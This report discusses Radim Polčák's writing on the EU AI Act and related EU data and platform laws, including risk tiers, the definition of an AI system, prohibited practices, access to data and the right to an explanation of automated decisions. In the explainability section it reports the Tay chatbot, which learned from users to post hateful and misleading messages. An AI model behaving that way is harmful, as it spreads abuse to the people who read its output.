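# Radim Polčák on the EU AI Act and European digital regulation

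## Polčák's work and the EU laws it addresses

Radim Polčák is a Czech legal scholar, a professor in the Faculty of Law at Masaryk University in Brno and the university's vice-rector for development, legal affairs and information technologies. He works on legal theory and information technology law, and has published on artificial intelligence since at least 2018. His work relates to a group of laws that the European Union adopted between 2016 and 2024 to govern personal data, online services, data sharing and AI. The most recent of these, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), sets duties for those who develop, sell or use AI systems.

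The longest text on the Act published under Polčák's name is part of a Czech textbook with fourteen authors, *Právo informačních technologií* (Information Technology Law; Polčák, Loutocký and colleagues, 2024). The book is organised by practical problem, from domain names to cybersecurity, and has a separate chapter on AI. Polčák has also discussed the Act in a newspaper interview and lectured on it.

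### Posts and advisory roles

Polčák works at the Institute of Law and Technology in the Brno law faculty. He founded the international conference Cyberspace and two academic journals on law and technology, according to *O autorovi / autorech*, Wolters Kluwer's notes on the textbook's authors. He used to head the institute, and Masaryk University's *Curriculum Vitae*, with entries up to 2023, still lists him as head, but Wolters Kluwer says Matěj Myška, a specialist in intellectual property, has held the post since 2024. Polčák's vice-rectorship is more recent. The Czech business outlet e15 introduces him as vice-rector in its interview of 3 July 2026, *Na nástup umělé inteligence nejsme připraveni, říká prorektor Masarykovy univerzity Polčák*.

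From October 2017 to March 2018 he was a special adviser to the European Commission, the EU's executive, on robotics and data protection policy. The EU's thinking about AI was then at an early stage, and the textbook's AI chapter, *Umělá inteligence*, traces how it developed. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil-law rules for robots, which mainly concerned who should pay for harm caused by autonomous machines and what ethical principles should guide their design. EU leaders briefly addressed AI that October. The Commission responded to both in 2018 with a strategy paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, much of which covered investment and economic incentives. The next Commission proposed binding rules, the AI Act, in April 2021.

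The Commission published its strategy a month after Polčák's post ended, but the evidence does not establish a connection between the two. Masaryk University's *Curriculum vitae* (2019) confirms the dates and subject of the post, but not what he advised or whether the Commission took his advice.

In 2022 Polčák became the Czech national expert at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body for expert work on AI policy, and joined the Legislative Council, which advises the Czech government on draft laws. It is uncertain whether he still holds either role. The latest evidence for the GPAI role is the university's CV from about 2023, and GPAI merged its work with the OECD's in 2024. Wolters Kluwer listed him as a council member in the textbook of December 2024, but the government appoints the council's members, and a new cabinet took office in December 2025. The council reviews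 government bills, including the Czech bill on the AI Act, but his membership in 2024 does not establish that he took part in reviewing that bill.

His other advisory work is mostly about data and security. From 2017 he sat on the European Law Institute's advisory committee for principles for the data economy, a joint project with its American counterpart. From 2018 he was on the programme committee of a workshop on explainable AI in law. Wolters Kluwer also lists him as a member of the appeals commission of the Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB.

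### Why a directly applicable law still needs a Czech statute

EU legislation consists mainly of regulations and directives, which Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union defines. A regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. A company in Brno must comply with it from the date the regulation sets, and a Czech court applies it much as it would a Czech statute. A directive requires member states to achieve a result by a deadline but lets them choose the form and method. Each national parliament then writes the result into law, and a company's duties normally come from that law.

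Polčák has dealt with both regulations and directives. In 2016 he advised the Czech National Security Authority on bringing Czech law into line with the NIS Directive, the EU's first general cybersecurity law. The AI chapter covers the AI Act, which is a regulation, and a proposed directive on liability for AI, which would have required each country to adjust its own rules on compensation. The Commission has since withdrawn that proposal.

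Discussing with e15 whether large technology companies would follow the new rules, Polčák stressed that the rules come from a European regulation: "If it were only Czech law, nobody would talk to us." His argument is about bargaining power more than legal doctrine, because a global company can ignore the rules of a country of eleven million people far more easily than those of the whole EU market.

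The AI Act applies directly, but much of its enforcement depends on national law. Each member state must designate a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale or in use, and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify systems. The Act caps fines but leaves the detailed rules on penalties to the states. Czech law must therefore settle which offices do this work and under what procedure. Under the Czech constitution, a public authority may act only where a statute empowers it. Without a national statute, a company can have a duty under the Act while no Czech office has clear power to inspect or fine it. The gap is only partial, because the Commission itself supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models (models that can serve many tasks, such as large language models).

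Lawyers call the statute that fills this gap an adaptation act, since there is nothing to transpose. Czechia has had one for the EU's data protection regulation since 2019. For the AI Act, the Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ) promises in *AI Act v ČR* a minimal statute with no "gold plating", the practice of adding national duties to European ones. Domácí Politika reported in *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026) that, as of early November 2026, the cabinet had not yet debated the bill.

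### What the five laws govern

The textbook divides the law on AI into three connected areas. Ex ante compliance covers the duties someone must meet before selling or using a system. Ex post liability determines who is responsible for any harm afterwards, and rights to data determine what a developer may use to train a system. The AI Act mainly concerns compliance, so anyone who wants to know what the law requires of an AI system must also read other regulations. Four of them matter most for Polčák's work.

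The AI Act applies to AI systems placed on the EU market or used in the EU, even if the developer is based elsewhere. Its rules are stricter for uses that could do more harm, ranging from light transparency duties to outright bans. General-purpose AI models have separate rules.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, governs the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground to process such data, and the people concerned have rights against it, including the right to see the data it holds about them. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Polčák wrote about the duty of transparent communication for a 2020 Oxford University Press commentary on the GDPR.

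The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, covers online intermediaries, the companies that carry or host what others post, from internet access providers to social networks and marketplaces. A hosting company is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it acts promptly once it learns of it. It must also give users reasons when it removes their posts. The largest platforms and search engines must assess the risks their services create for society. Before the DSA, the exemption from liability was in an EU directive from 2000, and Polčák wrote about it in his 2010 article "The legal classification of ISPs", which the 2019 CV lists.

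The Data Governance Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/868, covers data that public bodies hold but cannot simply publish because it contains personal information, trade secrets or other people's intellectual property. It sets conditions for reusing such data but does not oblige public bodies to allow reuse. It also regulates companies that act as neutral go-betweens in data sharing, and organisations that collect data people donate for purposes such as medical research.

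The Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, mainly covers data from machines. It lets the user of a connected product, such as a car or a tractor, obtain the data that its use generates and have it passed to another company, such as an independent repair shop. The act also gives public bodies access to privately held data in exceptional situations such as emergencies, and makes it easier for customers to switch between cloud services.

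Polčák's own titles cover subjects related to these two acts, but not the acts themselves. He wrote on the reuse of public-sector information in 2012 and on information and data as legal concepts in 2016, years before the EU passed either act. Those articles can still show how he thinks about data in law.

### The textbook, the interview, the articles and the lectures

The textbook *Právo informačních technologií* is the most detailed source, but its authorship is the least certain. The publisher did not list AI among the announced topics of the first edition (Polčák, Myška and colleagues, 2018). Polčák and colleagues published a completely reworked second edition on 6 December 2024. Its AI chapter runs to nearly forty pages and covers the Act's bans, its rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, the exceptions, the problem of proving harm and the cost of access to data.

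The book does not credit its chapters to individual authors. This chapter borrows a long example from Polčák's 2024 article "Umělá inteligence v justici" (Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary), about Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users to post hateful messages. That suggests Polčák may have written the chapter, but co-authors often cite each other, and the publisher's notes name AI regulation as a speciality of only one contributor, Jakub Míšek, who works at the same institute. Because Polčák may have written all, some or none of the chapter, this report attributes its arguments to the textbook, which he led as first-named author.

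This matters most where the chapter turns from explanation to opinion. For example, it describes how a group of five experts reviewed the Commission's first draft of the Act, and only one objected to regulating a technology that is not dangerous in itself. The chapter does not name that expert, so readers should not assume it was Polčák. The chapter takes no side on whether AI needs its own law. It presents the arguments for and against as equally relevant, and the Act as a compromise between them.

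According to a library record, the book by Polčák and colleagues states the law as of 31 December 2023, but its AI chapter covers later law. The chapter quotes the final definition of an AI system and cites the final numbering of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in mid-2024. It is therefore a commentary on the finished text, written before any of the Act's duties applied. The first duties took effect on 2 February 2025, as epravo.cz's *Začala platit první vlna povinností dle AI Aktu* (2025) reports. The chapter also contains at least one factual error, dating the launch of ChatGPT to autumn 2021, a year too early.

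The e15 interview is a better and much more recent source for Polčák's personal opinion. The journalist Petr Weikert spoke to him while the EU was revising the Act through the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation. The remark about Czech law is a direct quotation, but the three summary points above the interview, including the claim that the Act took effect too early, are the editors' condensed wording. They are fair evidence of the position he took, but weak evidence of how firmly he put it or with what reservations.

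The articles are the only writings on AI that are certainly his alone, and most of them deal with how courts and public offices use the technology. Masaryk University's list of 301 publications, *prof. JUDr. Radim Polčák, Ph.D*, includes the 2024 article on the judiciary and another from the same year on AI in administrative practice. The book chapter *Zpracování judikatury prostřednictvím informačních technologií* (Polčák, 2024) discusses how courts might use generative and predictive systems to process case law. Two earlier articles address questions that the Act later made pressing: liability for AI (2018) and transparency when algorithms process people's rights (2019). Both predate the Commission's 2021 proposal, so they show his views on the problems but not on the EU's response.

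Several of Polčák's lectures have titles that match the subject. Masaryk University lists a 2023 invited lecture on certifying AI systems under the new EU framework, given when the Act was still a draft. A 2024 entry is titled "(pře)Regulace v právu IT", a pun that turns "regulation in IT law" into "overregulation". The title could introduce either a complaint about overregulation or an argument that the complaint is exaggerated. The closest match is a 2025 invited lecture, *Enforcing the AI Act: An Institutional-Normative Challenge*. Its title shows that he considered enforcement a problem worth a lecture, but the university's entry has no abstract, so it is unclear which institutions he had in mind or what he thought they should do.

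## What the AI Act regulates and how it grades risk

Before the AI Act existed, lawyers disagreed over whether AI needed a special law that regulated the technology itself, as nuclear law does. Nuclear law takes this approach because radioactive material is dangerous regardless of who holds it or why. The textbook chapter *Umělá inteligence* gives both positions on AI. Supporters of a special law pointed to the unusual character of the technology, the growing importance of its uses, and risks to practically every legal right. Opponents answered that the law should deal with AI's applications because AI, unlike nuclear technology, is not dangerous in itself.

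The Act's structure supports the chapter's view that legislators in effect accepted both arguments. Its scope depends on the technology, since it excludes software that is not an AI system, however much harm that software does. The duties it imposes depend mostly on how the system is used. A bank will have to meet strict conditions if it scores loan applicants with an AI system, but not if its staff add up points from a fixed table, even though an applicant can be refused a loan under either method.

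The same dispute came up among the five experts mentioned earlier, whom a research project under the Czech Ministry of Industry and Trade brought together to criticise the Commission's first draft. Only one objected to regulating AI as such. According to the chapter, the other four tolerated it mainly because the draft graded duties by risk, so that the widest and least risky group of systems carried obligations practically anyone could meet. Five people on one project are weak evidence of expert opinion, but their reasoning matters because it makes the case for regulating the technology depend on whether the grading works.

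### What counts as an AI system

A legal rule usually imposes duties when a condition is met, such as something being an AI system. *Umělá inteligence* argues that "artificial intelligence" makes a poor condition because the term is strongly metaphorical. It likens software to a mind without specifying how alike the two must be, so a judge has little to test. The definition changed substantially between the Commission's draft, the positions of the Parliament and the Council, and the final compromise. The chapter calls the compromise version not very comprehensible.

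The final text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect its physical or virtual surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements, of which autonomy, adaptability and inference need the most explanation.

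Autonomy means relative independence from the surroundings, including people. According to the chapter, this is the real attraction of AI systems, because they can replace human work. It also creates a problem for liability. Lawyers naturally look for analogies in the existing rules on harm by things that act partly on their own, such as animals and machines. But people get a dog mainly to spend time with it and a car to drive it, whereas they buy a robotic lawnmower so that it will work without their attention or presence. Although the chapter ends with this contrast, it follows that a rule expecting owners to watch over their property fits badly when they bought it so that they wouldn't have to.

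The legal threshold for autonomy is much lower than the lawnmower example suggests. The European Commission counts a system as autonomous enough even if a person has to type in every input, as long as the system generates an output that no human manually controlled or exactly specified.

The textbook's description and the legal definition differ more on adaptability. The chapter describes systems that teach themselves, where the programmer writes code for learning and the system works out from data how to operate. Many AI systems learn this way during development. The legal term, however, refers to change after deployment, which a system "may" show but does not have to under the definition, so a spam filter that learned from labelled emails and never changes again is still an AI system.

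Inference is an indispensable element of the Act's definition of an AI system. The European Commission includes both machine learning and older methods that reason from knowledge encoded by experts, such as early programs for medical diagnosis. It excludes ordinary database searches, chess programs that rely on classical rules of thumb, and forecasts that merely repeat last week's average temperature. The Commission therefore reads the Act more broadly than the textbook, which presents the definition as a description of machine learning.

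That reading is open to challenge. The legal scholars Smuha and Yeung write in *The European Union's AI Act* that the emphasis on inference seems to exclude more traditional, rule-based systems, even though these can also cause harm. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

The chapter notes with some surprise that, despite all the bargaining, the definition came close to the European Parliament's 2017 description of a robot, which also combined autonomy, learning and adaptation. The main difference is that the Parliament's robot needed at least a small physical body.

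### Explainability and the Tay chatbot

A system is explainable if people can say how it reached a given output. The legal definition does not mention explainability, but *Umělá inteligence* treats its absence as typical of autonomous systems. The programmer decides what the system should learn and from which data. Training then sets an enormous number of variables, and nobody can work out a procedure from them. The chapter compares this to the brain, where observers can watch neurons fire but cannot identify the algorithm that turns a stimulus into a response. The comparison suits neural networks better than it suits old diagnostic programs, whose rules human experts wrote.

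The chapter's main example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to write original tweets that would be as popular as possible. Tay learned what users rewarded by analysing the most popular posts on Twitter, measuring success by followers, shares and reactions. It also adjusted to the response its own tweets received. Soon it was producing many hateful messages and some misleading ones. Microsoft withdrew it, tried to repair it and released it again. According to the chapter, Tay then behaved even worse, and Microsoft shut it down for good.

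The textbook concludes that a system like Tay depends little on its programmer's will and heavily on the environment that supplies its data. If Twitter's users had most admired elegant posts about Greek philosophy, Tay would have sounded like a distinguished scholar. The chapter even denies that the programmer contributed at all to the difference between a philosophy machine and a hate machine.

Microsoft bears some responsibility for how its chatbot Tay behaved, because it made popularity the goal, had Tay learn from Twitter and let it keep learning in public. The AI Act is based on the assumption that people can control such choices. It requires developers of high-risk systems to check that their training data are suitable and representative and to look for bias.

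Those checks are part of ex ante regulation. The lack of explainability causes the most difficulty in ex post liability, where an injured person may have to prove how a system caused the damage when even its developer cannot explain why it acted as it did. According to the chapter, the same difficulty arises wherever a rule obliges a deployer, the person or organisation using a system under its own authority, to tell outsiders how the system works, as the GDPR does for some automated decisions. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have made such harm easier to prove. Without it, claims rest mainly on national law and general product liability rules.

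### Three grades of duty and five categories

The textbook offers its own simple way to read the Act's tiers, with three grades of duty that differ in their effect on who may take part. Inclusive regulation is close to symbolic, and almost anyone can comply. Exclusive regulation sets strict conditions in advance, and only those who meet them may enter the market. Restrictive regulation bans an activity outright.

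The Commission's 2021 draft had one tier for each grade. The final Act looks far more complicated, partly because generative AI arrived during the negotiations. *Umělá inteligence* counts five categories but maintains that the basic idea survived. On its account, legislators expanded the middle grade and added some duties, mostly about transparency, to the lightest one. The table applies that reading to each category and lists the duties as Smuha and Yeung describe them.

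| Category | Grade | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited systems | Restrictive | Software that reads employees' emotions at work | No sale or use, with narrow exceptions |
| High-risk systems | Exclusive | Software that ranks job applicants | Risk management, checks on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Exclusive | The largest language models | The duties in the next row, plus evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity |
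| General-purpose models without systemic risk | Exclusive | A smaller language model | Technical documentation, copyright compliance and a summary of training content |
| Other systems | Inclusive | A spam filter | Almost none |

General-purpose models fit this scheme least well. A developer of a smaller model has paperwork to do but needs no licence, so the conditions of entry are not strict. The duties also apply whatever anyone later does with the model. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs, so the test depends on the technology rather than its application. Supporters of technological regulation therefore got more of what they wanted here than one would expect from the three grades.

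A separate set of transparency duties applies across the five categories. The chapter lists four kinds of system subject to them: those that interact with people, generate content, make deepfakes, or recognise emotions. A chatbot that helps an authority decide who qualifies for welfare benefits can therefore be high-risk and also have to disclose to applicants that it is a machine.

The duties for chatbots and deepfakes took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output in a machine-detectable form.

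### One program, two purposes

Suppose a program ranks documents by how well they match a description. If a bookshop uses it to find titles that suit a customer's request, the program belongs among the "other systems" and the bookshop has almost no obligations under the Act. If an employer uses the same program to rank job applications, it is high-risk even if the code and training data are identical, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers recruitment and expressly includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

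According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, whether a system is high-risk depends on the intended purpose its provider specifies. A provider is the company that develops a system or puts it on the market. What happens if the provider sells a program for book catalogues and an employer uses it on job applicants?

The Act then treats the employer as the new provider, with a provider's duties. Under the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original provider must help by supplying documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system.

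A change of use can also move software from high-risk to prohibited. Software that reads emotions from faces is high-risk when a shop uses it to study customers, and the shop must inform them. The Act prohibits employers from using the same software on staff, except to protect health or safety. For systems like these, the law grades what people do with the software, which is largely what opponents of technological regulation wanted.

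### Prohibited practices

The bans work in two directions. They stop companies from putting certain systems on the market, and they stop anyone from using them against other people. Besides emotion recognition at work and in schools, *Umělá inteligence* lists these groups:

- manipulation that works below the level of awareness or exploits a person's vulnerability
- social scoring
- real-time biometric identification for law enforcement
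- biometric sorting of people by traits such as race, political opinion or sexual orientation
- prediction of crime from a person's profile
- face-recognition databases built from internet or camera images.

Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics. The chapter treats it as an indirect form of manipulation because people who know that a score will affect them change how they act. This explains why the ban on social scoring belongs beside the ban on manipulation, but it does not describe the legal test. According to Smuha and Yeung, the ban applies when a score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from. A secret score could therefore meet the test without changing anyone's behaviour.

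Real-time biometric identification lets police recognise people in public places as cameras film them. The Act prohibits it except for three purposes: searching for particular victims, preventing a specific and imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, and finding someone convicted or suspected of a listed serious crime. Police need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, though in urgent cases they may start without it. A country that wants to use the exceptions must also pass its own law.

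The Commission's 2021 proposal already had three exceptions to the ban, as Smuha and Yeung point out, whereas the chapter describes a strict original ban that gradually weakened. The Parliament tried to remove the exceptions, and the final negotiations restored them. Smuha and Yeung also object that the exceptions give states a reason to install suitable cameras everywhere, which police could later use for more than the law intended.

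The newest prohibition came after the textbook. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned "nudification" apps, which produce realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus. In *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas traces the provision to the Council's negotiating position of March 2026 and a similar demand from the Parliament. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, by the lawyer Jarovsky (2026), notes that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

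The ban requires more than a technical ability to make such images. Under the European Union regulation, a provider breaks the law if producing the material is the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks the law if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes and the provider has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards, which might include filters, training the model to refuse, or ways to detect abuse. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

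This complicates the textbook's three grades. A general image generator may stay on the market only if it has good safeguards. For its provider, the prohibition therefore works as a condition of entry, which is how the textbook defines exclusive regulation.

### Does the grading put systems in the right place?

The experts tolerate a law on AI as such because its lowest tier burdens almost no one, and the textbook defends the law for the same reason. The European Commission goes further, stating that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. That is slightly too strong, because the Act also obliges every provider and deployer to attend to AI literacy, meaning that staff who work with AI should understand it. When the EU revised the law in 2026, legislators acknowledged that this duty had added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies. They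 reduced it to taking measures that support literacy, without requiring a guaranteed level for any individual. The textbook's defence is therefore mostly right, and somewhat more so now than when the book appeared.

The AI Act's risk-based approach answers the complaint that the Act overregulates harmless software. Critics of this approach worry instead that the Act sorts systems badly. Smuha and Yeung argue that a fixed list of high-risk uses will inevitably include some harmless systems and miss some harmful ones. Even a listed system can escape the strict duties if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk. Providers of high-risk systems also judge which remaining risks are acceptable, though other people will suffer the harm.

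The Act limits this discretion. Providers who claim the exemption must document their reasons and register the system, and they cannot claim it for a system that profiles people. The program that ranks job applicants would probably not qualify for that reason. But the provider still makes the first assessment, and it has a financial interest in the result.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Act. Taking normative imbalances seriously*, Araszkiewicz, Nalepa and Pałosz (2024), of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, expect companies to respond to that incentive. They argue that the gap between the grades is so large that firms may put more effort into qualifying for an exemption than into meeting the requirements. The exemption's vague wording makes this easier, since it covers systems that perform a "narrow procedural task". If authorities read it strictly, they warn, businesses may move to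 countries with fewer restrictions. Nobody can yet check these predictions against practice, because the high-risk duties have been postponed.

The criticism is stronger than the defence on this point, because a light lowest tier is an advantage only if the systems in it are harmless. Tay, the textbook's own example of machine learning gone wrong, would have been in that tier. A chatbot that posts on a social network is not on the high-risk list, so today's Act would have required Microsoft to do little more than disclose that Tay was a machine and mark its output. Stopping the hateful posts would have been left to other laws, such as the Digital Services Act and national rules on hate speech.

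## Access to data and the transparency of automated decisions

The EU's first AI policy contained almost no new law. *Umělá inteligence* contrasts Jean-Claude Juncker's European Commission (2014 to 2019), which relied mainly on economic incentives, with Ursula von der Leyen's, which followed it and has relied more on legislation. The chapter says it is debatable how far the text of a law can solve systemic problems caused by technological change. It does not develop the point, so the remark is a doubt about legislating in this field rather than a verdict on the AI Act.

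The Commissions differ only in degree. The GDPR became law in 2016, under Juncker. Kovarik (2026), in *Pravidla digitalni ekonomiky*, a Czech policy paper, also cites a 2017 regulation that lets people use their online subscriptions while travelling in other member states. According to Kovarik, companies did not generally see such laws as an excessive burden, even when they cost money, partly because the laws were meant to open up trade across the EU.

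### Investment as a way to protect rights

The Juncker Commission set out its approach in the 2018 strategy *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. According to the textbook chapter, the Commission started from the fact that the most important general-purpose models came mainly from the United States and China, and it saw private investment in research as Europe's best chance of catching up. It reasoned that if the dominant systems came from the EU, their development and use would naturally rest on European values, and the rights that express those values would be easier to enforce against the companies deploying the systems. Economic policy was therefore meant to protect rights as well as create wealth.

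The chapter explicitly agrees with the Commission about investment. It reports the claims about values and enforcement as the Commission's assumptions, without endorsing them.

The claim about values is less convincing than the one about enforcement. A company in Brno that trained a chatbot on the same Twitter posts as Tay would probably have had the same trouble as Microsoft, whatever its values. The AI Act applies to foreign companies too, but authorities can enforce it more easily against a company with offices and assets within their reach. Both claims depend on Europe producing the dominant systems, and the chapter acknowledges that the outlook for this was no better when the textbook appeared in 2024.

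### Europe's data and the copyright obstacle

According to the chapter, Europe's main advantage over the United States and China is the scale and richness of its data. The chapter emphasizes the literature, art and music that European cultural institutions hold, and claims that no other part of the world has anything remotely comparable. It makes a similar claim for health care, education, public transport and geography. It gives no figures for these claims, and the one about culture would be hard to defend if Europe were compared with China or India. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that a developer who wants a system to work well in Czech needs a lot of Czech text, which Czech libraries have.

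Developers can only use data they can access, so the 2018 strategy concentrated on availability, especially the obstacles to opening up public-sector data. It also raised the problem of access to private industrial data, which the chapter describes as rather visionary for its time.

The chapter's main criticism is that the strategy practically ignored copyright. Training a system normally involves copying works, which copyright owners can forbid, so a developer needs either permission or a legal exception. Copyright in the EU is also still largely national, so a developer may need to obtain rights to the same novel country by country. The chapter describes it as a paradox that physical goods have a single market while creative works have neither a single market nor a single EU-wide legal title.

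The chapter accepts that the Commission could not have foreseen generative AI in 2018, but argues that copyright was already a clear obstacle to machine learning. The European Parliament had anticipated questions about intellectual property in its 2017 resolution on robots, which makes the omission harder to excuse. In its defence, the Commission was dealing with part of the problem elsewhere, having proposed a copyright directive in 2016 with an exception for research organisations to carry out text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections.

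The EU's 2019 directive went further by letting anyone mine works to which they have lawful access, unless the owner has reserved the right to refuse. The AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations. These rules reduce the need for individual permissions, but the EU still has no single copyright title.

Masaryk University lists a 2019 book chapter by Polčák on the digitisation of Czech cultural heritage and a 2020 chapter on the territoriality of copyright.

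### What the newer data laws changed

The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, addresses the public-sector problem, but public bodies may still refuse requests to reuse their data. Those that agree can, for example, let researchers analyse confidential records in a secure environment, but they generally may not grant one company exclusive access. The act's rules on reuse exclude data held by cultural and educational establishments, so they do not cover the collections that the textbook describes as most valuable. A 2019 directive on open data covers libraries, museums and archives, but not works whose copyright belongs to someone else.

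The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives access to industrial data mainly through the users of machines. A company that trains software to predict when tractors will break down has no right of its own to the manufacturer's data, so it must persuade enough farmers to have the manufacturer share theirs. The EU has gone further for health care, where a 2025 regulation will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make records available for purposes that include training algorithms, mostly from 2029.

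The Commission's 2018 concerns about public and industrial data have therefore led to changes in the law. Copyright remains the main limit on access to cultural data, as one would expect from the textbook's criticism.

### What Article 12 of the GDPR requires

Developers need access to data, and the people described in that data may want to know how a system uses it. Article 12 of the GDPR governs how an organisation must respond to them. ISW Legal's *Rights of the Data Subject* explains that the information must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easy to access, in clear and plain language. Replies are generally free and due within a month, though the organisation can extend the deadline by two months for complex requests.

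For certain automated decisions, Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 12 requires them to express it in a form an ordinary person can follow. A bank that sent a refused customer ten pages of accurate equations would not comply.

*Transparent information, communication and modalities for the exercise of the rights* (Polčák, 2020) explains the legal requirements of Article 12 of the GDPR in sixteen pages of the Oxford commentary. According to The Living Library's *The EU General Data Protection Regulation*, the commentary covers developments up to 1 August 2019, so it omits later rulings.

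### A refused loan

Polčák's doubts about the right to know a system's logic are clearest in *Procedural and Institutional Backing of Transparency in Algorithmic Processing of Rights* (2019). The article begins with the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller's principle that what officials do must match the rules the state has declared. Polčák describes rights that nobody can enforce as virtual rather than actual.

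One of Polčák's examples is an investigation of Google, whose Street View cars had collected data from wireless networks. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, could prove that the cars had collected data from unsecured networks but lacked evidence about secured ones. Google refused to hand over the data and paid a $25,000 fine for obstructing the investigation. He points out that even if Google had cooperated, it could have delivered a mass of raw data that the regulator had no means of interpreting, so legal powers alone would not have solved the problem.

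He applies the same thinking to someone whose loan application an algorithm has rejected. Suppose she suspects that the bank's software treats people from her neighbourhood unfairly, and she asks for the logic behind the decision. Polčák considers what the bank might owe her:

- **A list of factors.** The bank tells her that the software considers income, past debts and address. She still cannot tell how much her address mattered, or whether the software discriminates unlawfully.
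- **The code.** Copyright and trade secrets make this unlikely. If she did get the code, she would have to interpret it herself or accept an explanation that she could not check against it.
- **A chance to test the system.** She could vary the inputs and see what comes out. Polčák thinks she would need a team of experts and a supercomputer to learn anything useful about the logic, and that even this would give no proper picture of a system that had taught itself.

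The law does not say which of these she should receive. Polčák argues that if a court simply ordered the bank to provide information on the logic of processing her application, neither the bank nor anyone else would know what it had to do. He concludes that the right is really a general principle, with no practical meaning for complex systems.

Polčák is too pessimistic about testing. The applicant can learn something useful without reconstructing the whole algorithm. If she could resubmit the same application with only her address changed, and the software approved it, she would know that her address had made the difference. That would not yet prove unlawful discrimination, but an authority that ran the same comparison on thousands of applications could find a pattern of unequal treatment even if nobody could explain how the system produced it.

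The Court of Justice has also made the right more definite since Polčák wrote. In February 2025 it ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, in the intelligible form that Article 12 requires. Sending a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could.

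For the loan applicant, this might mean learning that she would have got the loan with an income 200 euros higher. She could act on that even if nobody could explain the software as a whole. The ruling therefore resolves much of Polčák's complaint that nobody could say how to comply. It does less to address his other concern, that she cannot check whether the explanation is true. When a company invokes trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a court or a data protection authority, which needs someone who can understand the information and then decides what the customer may see.

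### Who could check the algorithm

Polčák's 2019 article treats that as a separate, institutional problem. If programmers wrote a discriminatory rule by hand, one of them could in principle testify about it, though he thinks this is about as likely as Google incriminating itself. If the system learned the rule from data, even its creator may not be able to find or fix the fault. He therefore argues that the law must treat all but the simplest algorithms as black boxes, or nearly so.

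Polčák looks for a model in Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy novels, where a computer called Hex runs on ants. Its creator, Ponder Stibbons, does not know exactly what happens inside Hex, but has the experience and judgment to sense when its results are wrong. Polčák uses this example to propose that the law should involve people with technical competence in checking and correcting algorithms, even if they hold no official position. He notes that cybersecurity and data protection law already rely heavily on rules that service providers develop for themselves.

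He also sees why the law could not adopt Pratchett's model in full. Creators are not always as capable or available as Stibbons, and the rule of law does not allow someone to condemn a machine on personal authority alone. Yet he thinks authorities may sometimes have to declare an algorithm unlawful without a complete logical explanation of the fault, which he calls "highly problematic". A bank could hardly appeal against a decision based on an expert's intuition. Large-scale testing would reduce this problem, because a judge can give reasons based on a pattern of refusals without describing how the software works. He leaves the question of how much reasoning should be required to further research.

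Infantino and Bussani (2025), in their *Introduction* to a collection of studies on Central and Eastern Europe, describe litigation over public bodies' use of algorithms and AI as very limited so far. That fits Polčák's worry about rights that exist only on paper, but it could also mean that public bodies there make few automated decisions.

### Protecting people rather than data

In *Getting European data protection off the ground*, Polčák (2014) had raised a more basic objection while the GDPR was still a draft. He compared European data protection to an airliner built on a car's suspension. In his view, the law focused on data when it should have focused on people. It treated personal data as a kind of property, although the value and danger of information depend on who uses it, when and for what. A DNA profile might save lives, do nothing or ruin a reputation. He argued that data never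 harm anyone merely by existing, and that the law should regulate how their use affects individuals and society.

He criticised the right to erasure on the same grounds. An authority deciding whether to delete information must weigh its value at a particular moment, but that value can change with time and audience. The authority also cannot decide solely on whether the information is true, because true information can do harm.

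In the same journal issue, the legal scholar Koops (2014) was harsher than Polčák, calling European data protection law dead and predicting that the reform would fail to revive it. Polčák wanted to rebuild the law around people and thought it might even help states work out how far their authority extends online.

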